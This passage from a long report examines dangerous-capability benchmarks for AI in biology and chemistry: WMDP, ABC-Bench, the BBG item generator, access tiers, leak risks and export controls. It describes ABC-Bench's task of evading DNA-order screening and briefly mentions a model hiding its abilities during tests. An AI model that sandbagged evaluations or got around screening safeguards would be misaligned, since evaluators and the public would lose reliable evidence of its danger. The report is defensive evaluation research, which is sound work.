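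Both sets are also multiple-choice tests of knowledge. The comparison supports the claim that a model that knows the milder facts tends to know the more dangerous ones. Li, Pan and colleagues also say it shows that models with lower scores are less capable of helping with misuse, but the experiment does not establish this because no one tried to do anything with the answers.

### How newer models score

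*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology and chemistry scores for four open models released in 2025, including CWM, the model it assesses. Its table also includes GPT-4, the strongest model in the original paper. The testing methods may have differed, so the comparison with GPT-4 is rough.

| Model | Biology (%) | Chemistry (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 64.7 |
| CWM | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 64.6 ± 4.5 |
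| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 65.9 ± 4.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 73.3 ± 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 76.5 ± 4.2 |

The biology questions still distinguish CWM from the others, but they don't separate the two best models, and the best score is only about four points above GPT-4's. The chemistry scores are more spread out, but there are fewer questions, so the margins of error are wider, and those of the top two models overlap. By June 2025, Ho and Berg already considered WMDP largely saturated: leading models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. They also thought that many of the questions resembled a science quiz, perhaps because the benchmark was designed with unlearning in mind.

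Some of the high scores may reflect memorization. Li, Pan and colleagues say they drew many biology questions from open-access papers, which were probably in the models' training data. The questions have also been public since 2024, so later models may have trained on them.

Developers still use the benchmark. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score for all 408 chemistry questions. It describes the score as a measure of knowledge relevant to chemical threats, not of the ability to make or use a weapon, and notes that the test doesn't measure whether a model would give dangerous help in conversation.

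### Mixing harmless and harmful tasks in ABC-Bench

Multiple-choice questions are a poor way to test an AI agent, a model that can use software tools to carry out a task. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* says that ABC-Bench, by contrast, tests what models can do instead of what they know. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the benchmark from three tasks:

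- In Fragment Design, the agent divides a DNA sequence into short pieces that a company could make and a laboratory could join.
- In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes the code for a robot to join such pieces.
- In Screening Evasion, it tries to get pieces past the checks that DNA companies use to catch dangerous orders.

Molecular biologists do the first two tasks every day, while the third, Screening Evasion, is openly about defeating a safeguard. Together the three cover part of a possible route to a dangerous DNA sequence, so the benchmark splits a hazardous project into mostly harmless parts. SecureBio published the prompts for the two ordinary tasks and withheld the one for Screening Evasion. Software marks all three, for instance by checking whether the DNA pieces would assemble correctly.

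*ABC-Bench* justifies its publication partly by saying that its tasks test capabilities already documented in public literature. But it also says that Screening Evasion has no published protocol, and suggests that this is why models did worst on it. The justification therefore fits the two tasks whose prompts the paper released, and the lack of a published method is a good reason to withhold the third.

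They tested eight models ten times on each task and compared them with biologists who had at least two years' experience of programming in Python:

| Task | Experts' mean score | Models' mean scores | Models with a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| Screening Evasion | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 of 8 |

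The measured gap between models and experts probably overstates the real one. SecureBio made everyone write code, whereas a biologist would normally design DNA pieces with a dedicated tool or by hand. Some of the experts' mistakes were programming errors. Also, only 9 to 13 experts did each task.

The missing scores matter more for item design. SecureBio worded the Screening Evasion prompt to hide its purpose, but three models refused every time and a fourth refused about 90% of the time. Refusals don't count towards the scores, so the most hazardous task yielded no usable result for half the models. On WMDP, gpt-oss-120b refused only 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other three models in the preparedness report refused none. Milder items are safer, and models will also usually answer them.

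### What a proxy score can support

A high proxy score is evidence of danger only if it predicts performance on the hazardous task. Li, Pan and colleagues say that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps of an attack. Ho and Berg also consider low scores on such benchmarks reassuring and high scores ambiguous.

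The reasoning depends on the proxy testing knowledge that a dangerous model would almost certainly need. Suppose evaluators ask 1,000 models proxy questions about the Brannock-Vale 7 safe, and 200 of the models could talk a burglar through opening it. Nearly all the dangerous models know the basics of the safe, so 196 of them pass. Of the 800 harmless models, 480 also pass because they know the basics, though they don't know the fault.

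Of the 324 models that fail, 4 are dangerous, or about 1%. Of the 676 that pass, 196 are dangerous, or 29%. Before the test, any given model had a 20% chance of being dangerous, so failing changes the estimate much more than passing does.

If every model passed, a pass would leave the estimate at 20%. Saturation therefore removes the low scores, which were the informative ones, and also stops the test from ranking the best models.

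A low score isn't reassuring if dangerous models often fail the proxy too. If 60 of the 200 dangerous models failed it, about 16% of all the models that failed would be dangerous, only slightly less than the original 20%.

This can happen because a model can get the missing knowledge from somewhere else. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats, and used the WMDP biology questions to measure the effect. The filtered models scored low and resisted long attempts to retrain them on the missing subject, but they could still use the knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Similarly, a model with no knowledge of the Brannock-Vale 7 might fail every proxy item and still help a burglar who uploads the manual. An evaluator can check for this by giving the model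 documents and a search engine and repeating the test.

Further training can also restore unlearned knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues found that training on computer-security texts restored the score of a model that had unlearned the subject. A low score after unlearning therefore gives little assurance when anyone can download and retrain the model's weights.

A model may also be able to answer a question correctly and not do so. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) describes SciGuard, a system built on GPT-4 and instructed to choose an option at random whenever a question might involve anything hazardous. GPT-4 alone scored 69% on the WMDP chemistry questions, and SciGuard scored 43%. If SciGuard guessed on some questions and did as well as GPT-4 on the rest, it guessed on about 59% of all the questions. The lower score may reflect better protection against misuse,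 as the paper claims, but the underlying model's ability in chemistry was unchanged, and anyone who removed the instructions could use it. A model that had learned to hide its abilities during tests could produce the same misleading result without any instructions.

High scores can mislead as well. A model may have memorised a fact that it can't apply, or it may pick the right option from clues in the wording. O'Brien and colleagues made subsets of the WMDP biology questions to reduce such shortcuts. A high score on these subsets is better evidence of knowledge, though not of the ability to carry out an attack.

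Li, Pan and colleagues suggest using a WMDP score as a first filter, with models above some threshold going on to fuller testing, for example by biosecurity experts. An evaluator could do the same with the safe, giving proxy items to every model and item 212 only to those that pass. That would expose the dangerous item less often, though the reduction would be smaller if more models passed. To check whether the proxies predict results on item 212, the evaluator would also have to give it to some models that failed them, so someone still has to write the dangerous item and keep it secure.

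## Item generators as sensitive assets

Hazardous items take experts time to write and lose value with use, so an evaluator who tests every new model soon needs more. An item generator can supply them. The term covers all the templates, seed facts, prompts, models and answer checkers used to produce new items.

### How a generator works

A generator for the safe test would start from a threat model, in this case a burglar who wants to open a Brannock-Vale 7 without damaging it. The evaluator breaks this into tasks, such as recognising the safe, working out what state the drum is in and getting past the lock. Each task becomes one or more templates, which are questions with blanks:

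> A Brannock-Vale 7 is locked and its timing drum has stopped at [position]. You have [tools] and [amount of time], you know [fact about the safe], and [complication]. Explain how to open the door.

Seed facts fill the blanks in a question template. Five blanks with ten possible values each give 100,000 items from 50 seed facts. A language model can also suggest values or reword the questions. An expert or a program then confirms the answer. For a question about opening a safe, the program might be a simulation of the lock that takes a list of steps and reports whether the door would open.

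The figure of 100,000 exaggerates how much the test covers. If the answer depends only on the drum's position and the complication, there are at most 100 different answers.

Educational testing used item generators, under the name automatic item generation, long before anyone tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. The motive, according to *Prompting Strategies for Language Model-Based Item Generation in K-12 Education* (2025), is that writing items by hand takes expertise, repeated revision and extensive trials. *What Reaches Expert Review?* (2026) explains that classical item models specify a structure that every generated item inherits, and that language models have extended the method to subjects that suit templates less well. The paper adds that when items are easy to generate, review becomes the bottleneck, because somebody still has to decide which items are good.

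Software can do part of this review. *Automated item evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on a large testing programme's records of accepted and rejected items to predict decisions on new ones. Predicting an item's difficulty is harder. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), Wang, Jiao and colleagues asked language models to rate items from a large reading and writing test. All the models struggled with the hard items, and GPT 5.4 tended to rate items as easier than they were. An evaluator who relied on such ratings could build a harder test than intended and so underestimate the models tested.

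Biological benchmarks vary in how much of their item writing they automate. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, built one of its tests by combining four basic hazards with a fixed set of templates. The paper gives no margin of error because the combinations are not a sample of real attacks. For *BioTIER*, 15 experts with doctorates wrote all 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of review, and the team then wrote more prompts to fill gaps in coverage.

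### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation (BBG) framework is a process for producing test items about bacterial weapons. Two American companies, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, described it in three papers. People wrote most of the material, so the process is only partly automated, but it follows the same path from threat model to finished item as an automatic generator.

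In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) describe the threat model. They worked with ten biosecurity experts to divide an attack into 9 categories of activity and 27 smaller elements. The experts then listed 117 tasks, marked each as essential or merely helpful, and estimated how much an AI model might assist with it.

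Seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask about these tasks. The team included the beginners because unskilled attackers are more common than skilled ones and may gain more from a model's help. The team then discarded questions that were easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates and set aside questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

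The next stage turned questions into prompts, the exact wording a model receives. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from web-based writing, exercises in which people played attackers, and existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates and poor prompts, and kept only those a person could not easily answer with ordinary search tools. The final set had 1,010 prompts, about one in seven of the candidates.

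*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) presents this set in three versions. The first names a bacterium or place wherever a prompt needs one, the second leaves the bacterium blank, and the third leaves both blank. The second and third versions are templates that a tester fills in with seed facts.

The team published its procedure, the nine categories, the elements of the first five, some sample tasks and questions, and the number of tasks in each category. It restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because the list could serve as a "blueprint" for an attack. It had judged the categories and elements too general to add anything to the public literature, but after a hazard review it withheld the details of the last four categories. People with a record of work on AI safety can request the full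 schema. The redaction is uneven because the main text includes sample tasks from one of the four restricted categories.

The prompts have no answer key. Ackerman and colleagues argue that this minimises the information hazard and prevents developers from training models on the set. Leaving out the key removes the most dangerous part of each item, but developers could still train on the prompts. They could get answers from experts or another model, or they could train their model to refuse these particular prompts, which would improve its grade because the scoring formula lowers the risk score as refusals rise.

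Rating the answers also creates something close to an answer key, because anyone who obtained the rated replies could sort them by score and read the best. In a pilot, 15 experts rated 942 replies from one model for accuracy, completeness and danger. Accuracy averaged 7.3 out of 10 and completeness 4.8, so many replies were sound but left out steps. The team did not name the model because it had refused only about 8% of the prompts.

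*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), which proposes its own framework, criticises BBG for concentrating on tasks and lacking an explicit rubric for how misuse escalates. Such a rubric might improve the test but would also make the threat model more useful to anyone who stole it.

### What a thief gains from the generator

A burglar who steals the bank of 400 questions about opening safes gets only those questions and their answers. With the generator, he can produce the other 99,600, as well as any that the evaluator planned to use next year. The extra questions add little for someone who wants to open one safe, since one correct method is enough, but 100,000 questions with checked answers make a useful dataset for training an AI model as a burglar's assistant.

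The generator also contains the threat model. Its task list identifies which steps are essential and where an AI model might help. A thief who had only the questions would have to guess this from which ones were included.

A generator may also include a model that does not refuse hazardous requests. Many commercial models decline to write about weapons, so an evaluator who wants a model to draft or answer hazardous questions may need a version with its safeguards removed. A thief with access to that model could ask it anything, not just what the templates cover. BBG did not depend on such a model, and its team had no access to one even for the pilot.

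The answer checker is also valuable because it can be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI models, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The program only needs to recognise a good answer, not produce one. Someone with a simulation of the Brannock-Vale lock could therefore train a model to open the safe without seeing item 212.

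Someone who steals a checker might not even need to train anything. Suppose a method consists of four choices with ten options each, which makes 10,000 possible methods. If the checker reports only whether the whole method works, the thief may have to try all 10,000. If it marks each choice separately, as a four-point rubric does, he needs at most ten attempts. He picks the first option for all four choices, then the second for all four, and so on, and notes which points each attempt earns. Detailed marking therefore makes a stolen checker much more useful to the thief, although it is better for diagnosing what a model knows.

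Evaluators still have good reasons to build checkers. *ABC-Bench* recommends tests that can run quickly and in large numbers, because new models appear often and marking by hand is slow. Not every checker is dangerous, either. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests whether AI agents recognise dangerous requests among ordinary laboratory work. For an ordinary task, the correct result is to accept the work and raise no warning, so training on that signal would teach a model to approve harmless research.

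For training to work, the checker must also be accurate, and the model must sometimes succeed so that there is something to reinforce. A model that finds a fault in the lock simulation may learn to exploit the fault instead of learning to open the safe. None of the evaluation projects above reports that anyone has stolen a checker and trained a model with it, so the danger is still inferred from how training works.

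A bank of items can reveal much of its generator, which is a good objection to treating the generator as the greater secret. In 50 random items from the safe template, any particular slot value is missing with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and there is a 77% chance that all 50 seed facts appear. A bank of 400 items is practically certain to contain them all, so a thief who took it could rebuild the template without stealing it. The thief would still lack the checker and the task list, and if the right answer depended on all five slots together, the 400 answer keys would cover only 0.4% of the cases.

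A poor generator may also be less dangerous than a good bank. Six out of seven BBG candidates failed the filters, so a thief who took early drafts would still have to find the good ones. The generator is more sensitive than the bank when it includes a reliable checker, a detailed threat model or an unrestricted language model, but a list of blank templates on its own usually isn't.

### Public generators and secret seeds

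In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If a key leaks, its owner can change it, but replacing the whole system is slow and expensive. A public design also lets outsiders look for weaknesses.

An evaluator could try publishing the generator and hiding only its random seed, the number that determines which values the program picks. The evaluator would choose a new seed after the developer has finished training the model, generate 100 items, and publish the seed after the test. Because the same seed always produces the same items, anyone could then reproduce them.

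This works well against contamination in a subject such as arithmetic. A template for multiplying two eight-digit numbers has about eight quadrillion versions, and a model that has seen the template still has to multiply. It works less well for the safe, because a developer could generate all 100,000 items and train on every one. The seed must also be hard to guess. A four-digit seed allows only 10,000 possible tests, and a developer could prepare for all of them.

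Outsiders can also learn something from a public seed. *BioFirewall* includes a test with randomly generated harmless sessions, which its screening system should let through. With the published seed, 1234, the system raised no false alarms. *BioFirewall* also reports a trial with 20 seeds, in which one of the detectors wrongly flagged 1 session in 60 for 12 of the seeds. Readers who saw only the results for seed 1234 would not have known that they made the system look slightly better than it was.

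Keeping the seed secret does nothing to prevent misuse of a public generator. The seed determines which questions appear in this year's test, but anyone can produce other questions by running the generator with a different seed. For example, a burglar could run a public generator of safe-cracking questions with the seed 1 and get a working method. If the test's seed leaked, the evaluator could choose a new one to keep the test usable, but that would not make the safes more secure.

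The evaluator could instead treat the hazardous content as the key, publishing the procedure and some blank templates but hiding the seed facts, task list and checker. BBG comes close to this. But these parts make a poor key, because the evaluator cannot change the seed facts after a leak. Kerckhoffs's advice to keep the secret part small and assume that attackers will learn the rest still applies.

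### A drug-design program that proposed poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, had a program that designs possible medicines. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute, invited the company to a conference to discuss how its drug-discovery software could be misused. For the talk, its staff made the program propose toxic molecules instead, and it produced 40,000 in less than six hours. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described the exercise and how the company handled the output in a 2022 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The program designed molecules, not test items, but its owners also had to decide what to lock up.

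Urbina and Ekins first decided to stop. They did not use the computer to narrow down the list, and they tested none of the substances, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. In Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), they said that Urbina had encrypted the list and kept it on a computer without an internet connection.

Careful review of a text does not guarantee control over its release. Ekins says in a set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the text of an article before the authors submitted it. The authors withheld details of the method from readers but showed them to the journal's reviewers. The editor and reviewers then cut more from the text. The process took five months, and the article came out by mistake before anyone had told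 the authors.

After publication, White House staff asked for the list. Radiolab reports that Ekins refused them, as well as scientists who asked. This kept the number of copies low, but it also let one company's chief executive decide what a government could see, with no agreed procedure for the request.

The company protected the list of molecules more visibly than the means of producing another list. In a passage from the commentary, reposted on MetaFilter as *it's about ethics in drug discovery*, the researchers acknowledge that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. They also note that their toxicity models were meant to help avoid poisons, and that better prediction of toxicity also makes it easier to steer towards it. These models are the nearest real parallel to an answer checker that could help an attacker.

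It is uncertain how much harm the secrecy prevented. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, told Radiolab that the article was too alarmist, because having a list of molecules is far from having a weapon. She also told Scientific American that regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology makes weapons easier to develop. Ekins himself later asked whether the work should have happened, and recommended weighing risks against benefits before starting such a project.

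### Protecting the parts

A generator's owner can protect its parts in different ways. In the table, "reported" means a project says it has used the measure, and "proposed" means the measure is only a suggestion for item generators.

| Part | Protection | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and task list | Show the details only to vetted people | Reported by BBG |
| Templates | Leave hazardous names blank | Reported by BBG, as a way to reuse prompts |
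| Seed facts | Store them apart from the templates | Proposed |
| Language model and its prompts | Run the model offline and log every request | Proposed |
| Answer checker | Return only pass or fail, and limit the number of attempts | Proposed |
| Output | Encrypt it and keep it offline | Reported by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals |

Some projects also design individual parts to be less sensitive. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes steps to ensure that a rubric in its biological testing would not itself be an information hazard. *BioDisclose* gives every item a code for its subject area, scenario, type of approach and variant, so researchers can group results and repeat the statistics without seeing the sensitive details.

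Rejected drafts need protection too, because an item rejected for poor wording or duplication may still contain a dangerous fact. If the evaluator trains an automatic reviewer on past decisions, as *Automated item evaluation* did for ordinary tests, the training data will include these drafts, and the trained model may retain parts of them. If an outside company runs the generator for the evaluator, it also receives the seed facts in the prompts.

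Outsiders may want to use a generator without holding a copy. Urbina and his co-authors proposed giving people access to drug-design models through an application programming interface (API), through which a program accepts requests and returns results. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), which summarizes their commentary, adds that code and data would be available on request. Ekins suggested to Scientific American that an API could also limit how many molecules a user generates at once. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes basing access on a tool's risk and the kind of access a user wants. Evaluators could adapt these proposals, which concern scientific tools. An API for an answer checker would need a strict limit on attempts, because someone could otherwise use the checker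 to train a model without stealing a copy.

The most thorough protection would be separate custody, in which different people or organisations hold different parts of the generator. One custodian could hold the blank safe templates, another the seed facts and a third the lock simulation. They would combine the parts on an offline computer, generate 100 items, mark the model's answers and then remove the parts. If each custodian had an independent 5% chance of a leak in a year, the chance that all three leaked that year would be 0.05^3, or one in 8,000.

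Dividing an item generator among separate custodians protects it less than it might seem. All the parts are on the same computer during a test, so one dishonest operator could copy them together. The finished items also contain the seed facts, so a thief who stole the item bank would have little need to get them from their custodian. Reviewers have to see a question, its facts and its answer together to find mistakes, which creates more copies. Separate custody also makes the generator easier to lose, because the evaluator cannot produce new items if any one custodian loses a part.

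The idea of dividing a generator between custodians comes from computer security, where engineers have long recommended requiring two separate keys for a sensitive action. Neither the BBG papers nor the published accounts of the Urbina case report such a division. The checker is the most sensible part to separate first, because the finished items do not reveal it and a test can run without it if experts mark the answers by hand.

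## Who may hold the items, and how they are stored

Colleagues review a test item, graders mark the replies, developers' computers receive the question, and other researchers may ask for a copy. The owner therefore has to decide who may hold which items. One way is to sort the items into access classes, each with its own rules about who may read them and on what terms.

An evaluator might sort the 400 questions about the Brannock-Vale 7 into three classes. Anyone may read the questions about what a timing drum does. Registered locksmiths and researchers may read those about ordinary repairs. The evaluator releases item 212 and the others that depend on the fault only through managed access, which means to vetted people, for a stated purpose and under conditions.

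### Sorting by subject or by content

Sorting items by subject is easiest. If the evaluator restricts every item that names the Brannock-Vale 7 safe, a clerk can apply the rule in an afternoon. But this rule restricts a harmless question about the colour of the handle and misses an item that describes the fault without naming the safe. Sorting by what each item reveals avoids both mistakes, but it requires experts, who may disagree.

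Several items together can also reveal more than any one of them does, for example when a writer has split a method among them. The evaluator therefore needs a record of which items each person already holds, and should judge a new request by what all the items that person would then hold reveal together.

### BioTIER's three sets

SecureBio's *BioTIER*, the July 2026 benchmark of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, sorts its 542 prompts mainly by content:

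| Set | Prompts | Contents | Who should get an answer from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow group of the highest-risk topics, such as evading the checks on DNA orders | Nobody, except biosecurity researchers after extra vetting |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
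| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general or well-known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

SecureBio also recommends that developers remove the Catastrophe Avoidance topics from their training data. Researchers who pass the extra vetting would test what a model can still do after such measures. In the harmless set, 10 of the 24 themes are close to the boundary, so a model that refuses any prompt with an alarming word will fail many of the prompts on those themes.

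A second label, the select-agent tag, marks any prompt in the two restricted sets that concerns a select agent, meaning a pathogen or toxin on an official control list. Developers can use the tag to keep those topics closed even to verified scientists. Anyone with the list can apply it consistently, but it cannot replace expert judgement because some prompts are about methods that work with many organisms, and others deliberately avoid naming one.

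The three sets govern what a model should tell its users, not who may hold the prompts. SecureBio shares the prompts on request with organisations that have a record of AI safety research, and intends developers to use them before releasing a model. Even the harmless prompts need some protection because a developer could train on them, so SecureBio kept a hold-out set to detect this.

One public model, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 prompts in the two restricted sets, so anyone who obtained the prompts could get replies to most of them. SecureBio checked only whether a reply contained what the prompt asked for, so someone who collected these replies would not know which were correct.

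The models' refusals slightly support the sorting. All 52 models consistently refused the same 10 prompts. Nine of these came from the Catastrophe Avoidance set, and the tenth concerned a select agent. About six of the ten would be expected in that set by chance, so the result is suggestive at most.

SecureBio acknowledges that verifying users is difficult. Scientists can share their passwords, other people can pose as scientists, institutions differ in how well they supervise their staff, and proof of who someone is does not show what they intend to do. The owner of an item bank has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. An owner who receives ten requests a year can interview every applicant, which a company with millions of users cannot do.

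### Terms for getting a copy

*BioDisclose* has more detailed terms for sharing. Its 480 prompts present 24 harmful scenarios in four disguises, such as a request for a textbook entry, with five wordings of each. The plan is to publish the scoring rubric, the analysis code, the overall results and generalised versions of the scenarios and templates. The original high-risk prompts, the technical details of the scenarios and the most dangerous replies stay restricted.

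An applicant for the controlled material should state the purpose of the research, the intended use, how he will handle the data and where he works. He should agree not to pass the material on, use it to make models more capable or publish it. He may receive only the part that his project needs. For example, a researcher who doubted the rubric for item 212 would receive that item and not the other 399.

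SecureBio looks at the applicant's record, while the BioDisclose terms emphasise the project. A record is hard to fake, but requiring one excludes newcomers. An owner could ask for both, since a persuasive project description is easy to write. The BioDisclose terms don't specify who would judge a request or how anyone would discover a breach.

The models' replies also need sorting, because a good reply to a hazardous question is itself a hazard. The BioDisclose team graded 2,400 replies from five models. By their counts, about 1,530 were refusals or general discussion, which they consider shareable after routine screening. About 810 included technical details, which they think may need redaction, and about 57 gave complete procedures, which they consider unfit for open release.

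A program assigned those grades. In a sample of 250 replies that people also graded, it missed about 9% of those with technical details or complete procedures. At that rate, the group for sharing would contain roughly 70 such replies, which the routine screening would have to catch. The sample deliberately over-represented the rarer grades, so the true figure could differ.

Another approach is to leave the most hazardous items out of the test. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio announced in 2025, has 322 questions about laboratory problems, 221 of them with an image. Its makers excluded a small amount of material they judged too hazardous, according to SecureBio's announcement, *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The announcement gives an e-mail address for questions but no terms for sharing the test. Excluding that material reduces what a leak could reveal, but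 leading models already beat most virologists on the remaining questions, so the answers are still valuable to a beginner.

Some owners restrict a benchmark mainly to keep its scores meaningful. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, comes from the company Scale AI and the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale's head of policy said they withheld the data so that models would not have seen it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. When such a benchmark is retired, its owners would need to decide separately whether to release any hazardous questions.

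An owner can also let an outside body judge requests. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Switzerland, manages access to hazardous protein-design data from an October 2025 paper in *Science*. Such a custodian can apply one procedure to every applicant, whereas Ekins had to decide alone whether the White House could see his company's list of molecules. But the custodian then holds another copy. Proposed biosecurity data levels, like laboratory biosafety levels, would apply graded controls to biological data more widely. A common scale would also help owners of item banks, because vetted recipients would know what protection another owner's label requires.

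### Export rules and foreign experts

An owner who has found a trustworthy expert may still need a government licence to show her an item. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, describe two sets of American rules:

- The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department runs, cover technology with both civilian and military uses. This includes proprietary information about how to produce certain pathogens and toxins.
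- The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs, cover military technology. This includes technical data on biological agents that someone has designed or modified for military purposes.

Under both sets of rules, giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. For example, showing a controlled prompt to a Canadian colleague in a Manhattan office counts as exporting it to Canada.

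Both sets of rules exempt information that is generally available to the public, but a company's confidential test results usually don't qualify, so the rules are more likely to cover a secret item bank than a published one. They may cover even items written only from public facts. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a model's new combination of public facts may count as new controlled information, and the same might be true of an item writer's combination.

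The rules matter because many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign. The *Science* paper, which exposed weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders and helped to fix them, had authors in the United States, Switzerland and Britain. A licence can take a month or more, while AI companies often try to finish testing within weeks. A company can delay its model, use only American experts, or go ahead without a licence and risk civil and criminal penalties.

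Using fewer experts can make the test worse. Suppose ten engineers know the Brannock-Vale 7 safe well, but similar rules for locks exclude four of them because they are foreign. If one of those four is the only engineer who knows a second way to open it, the remaining six may never discover that the rubric for item 212 marks a correct answer wrong.

The EAR are more flexible than the ITAR. They allow exports of certain biological technology without a licence to the 43 members of the Australia Group, countries that cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR require authorisation for almost any release of controlled data to a foreigner, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude biological agents. A British virologist might be free to read an item covered by the EAR but need authorisation to read one covered by the ITAR. Both departments can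 authorise repeated transfers to the same people for several years, which would suit a regular team of item writers.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also forbid American staff, anywhere in the world, from providing a service that they know may assist the design or production of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that honest testing should not count as such a service, but the Commerce Department has not confirmed this, and some researchers may avoid the work.

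They propose two remedies. One is guidance that confirms genuine safety testing is lawful, explains which licences to use and sets deadlines for decisions. The other is a narrow exemption for approved organisations that work with foreign experts. Its conditions might include staff screening, using experts from low-risk countries only, regular audits and keeping records for the government to inspect. Keeping these records would conflict with a policy of destroying old items, unless the records left out the items' text.

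The evidence that the rules obstruct testing is mostly legal analysis. Bloomfield and colleagues do not describe a prosecution or a specific test that a company cancelled. They cite OpenAI, which told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were an obstacle and asked for a general authorisation. OpenAI is well placed to know, but it would also benefit from lighter regulation. The rules may also help safety. A developer could be liable if its public model gives foreigners controlled information, so it has a reason to test the model before release.

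Information about nuclear weapons is subject to separate, stricter rules. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. This "born secret" doctrine covers people who have never seen a government document. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a court order against *The Progressive* over its hydrogen bomb article. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeal court decided whether the doctrine can bind private citizens who work from public sources.

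Even a trustworthy expert cannot safely write a realistic item on weapon design without a security clearance. The government would have to write such items itself or supervise cleared writers, and cleared staff would have to mark the replies.

### Authors, graders and backups

An item's authors are the first people to hold it, and they still know it after they hand it over to the owner. For the Virology Capabilities Test, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, people without the expertise tried to answer it by searching the web, and virologists answered selected questions for comparison with the models. These steps improved the test but also let more people read the questions.

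The owner can limit what each person takes away by having item writers work on the owner's computer, see only their own items and sign a confidentiality agreement. Typing part of an item into a search engine discloses that part to another company, so testers need to check the most hazardous items another way, such as by searching downloaded documents on an offline computer.

Graders need the question, the rubric and the reply, but not the rest of the bank. Giving people only what their task requires is called least access, and it does not always reduce the danger. Suppose each grader has an independent 1% chance of leaking all the items they hold. If one grader marks all 400 items, there is a 1% chance that all 400 leak. If ten graders mark 40 each, no grader can leak more than 40, but the chance that at least one of them leaks is about 10% (1 − 0.99^10). The expected number of leaked items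 is four in both cases.

Dividing the items among graders is sensible if the worst outcome is the loss of the whole bank, for example to someone who wants to train a model on it. If many items reveal the same fault, dividing them increases the risk, because more graders hold an item that reveals it and a thief needs only one. The evaluator would do better to give every item about that fault to one or two graders and divide the rest.

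Outside contractors create similar risks, and the owner cannot watch their offices. If they work on the owner's system, it can log who opened which item and when, and it should trigger an alarm if a contractor opens 390 items in an evening. But a log does not stop anyone from photographing a screen, and if it records the text of the items, it is another copy to protect.

If a contractor must have a copy, the owner can make small changes to its wording so that a leak can be traced. For example, item 212 is about how to open the door "without damaging it" in one copy, and how to open it "and leave it undamaged" in another. Suppose the owner chooses at random between two wordings of each item for each recipient. If ten items leak, the chance that a particular innocent recipient has the same ten wordings as the source is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024.

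Marked copies have limits. A thief can rewrite the text before passing it on, and two recipients who compare their copies can find the differences. A mark identifies the copy that leaked but not the person who leaked it, since someone may have stolen the copy from an honest recipient. The owner must also check that the different wordings are equally difficult, or the marks will affect the scores.

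Backups protect an expensive item bank against fire and failed disks, but each one is another copy that someone could steal. If a backup is encrypted, a thief can't read it without the key. The owner should therefore store the key separately from the backup and keep a spare, because losing the key means losing the backup. Encryption doesn't prevent a grader who is entitled to read the items from leaking them, or malicious software on the grader's computer from copying them. Old backups may also contain items that the owner has since deleted from the bank.

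### Developers' logs

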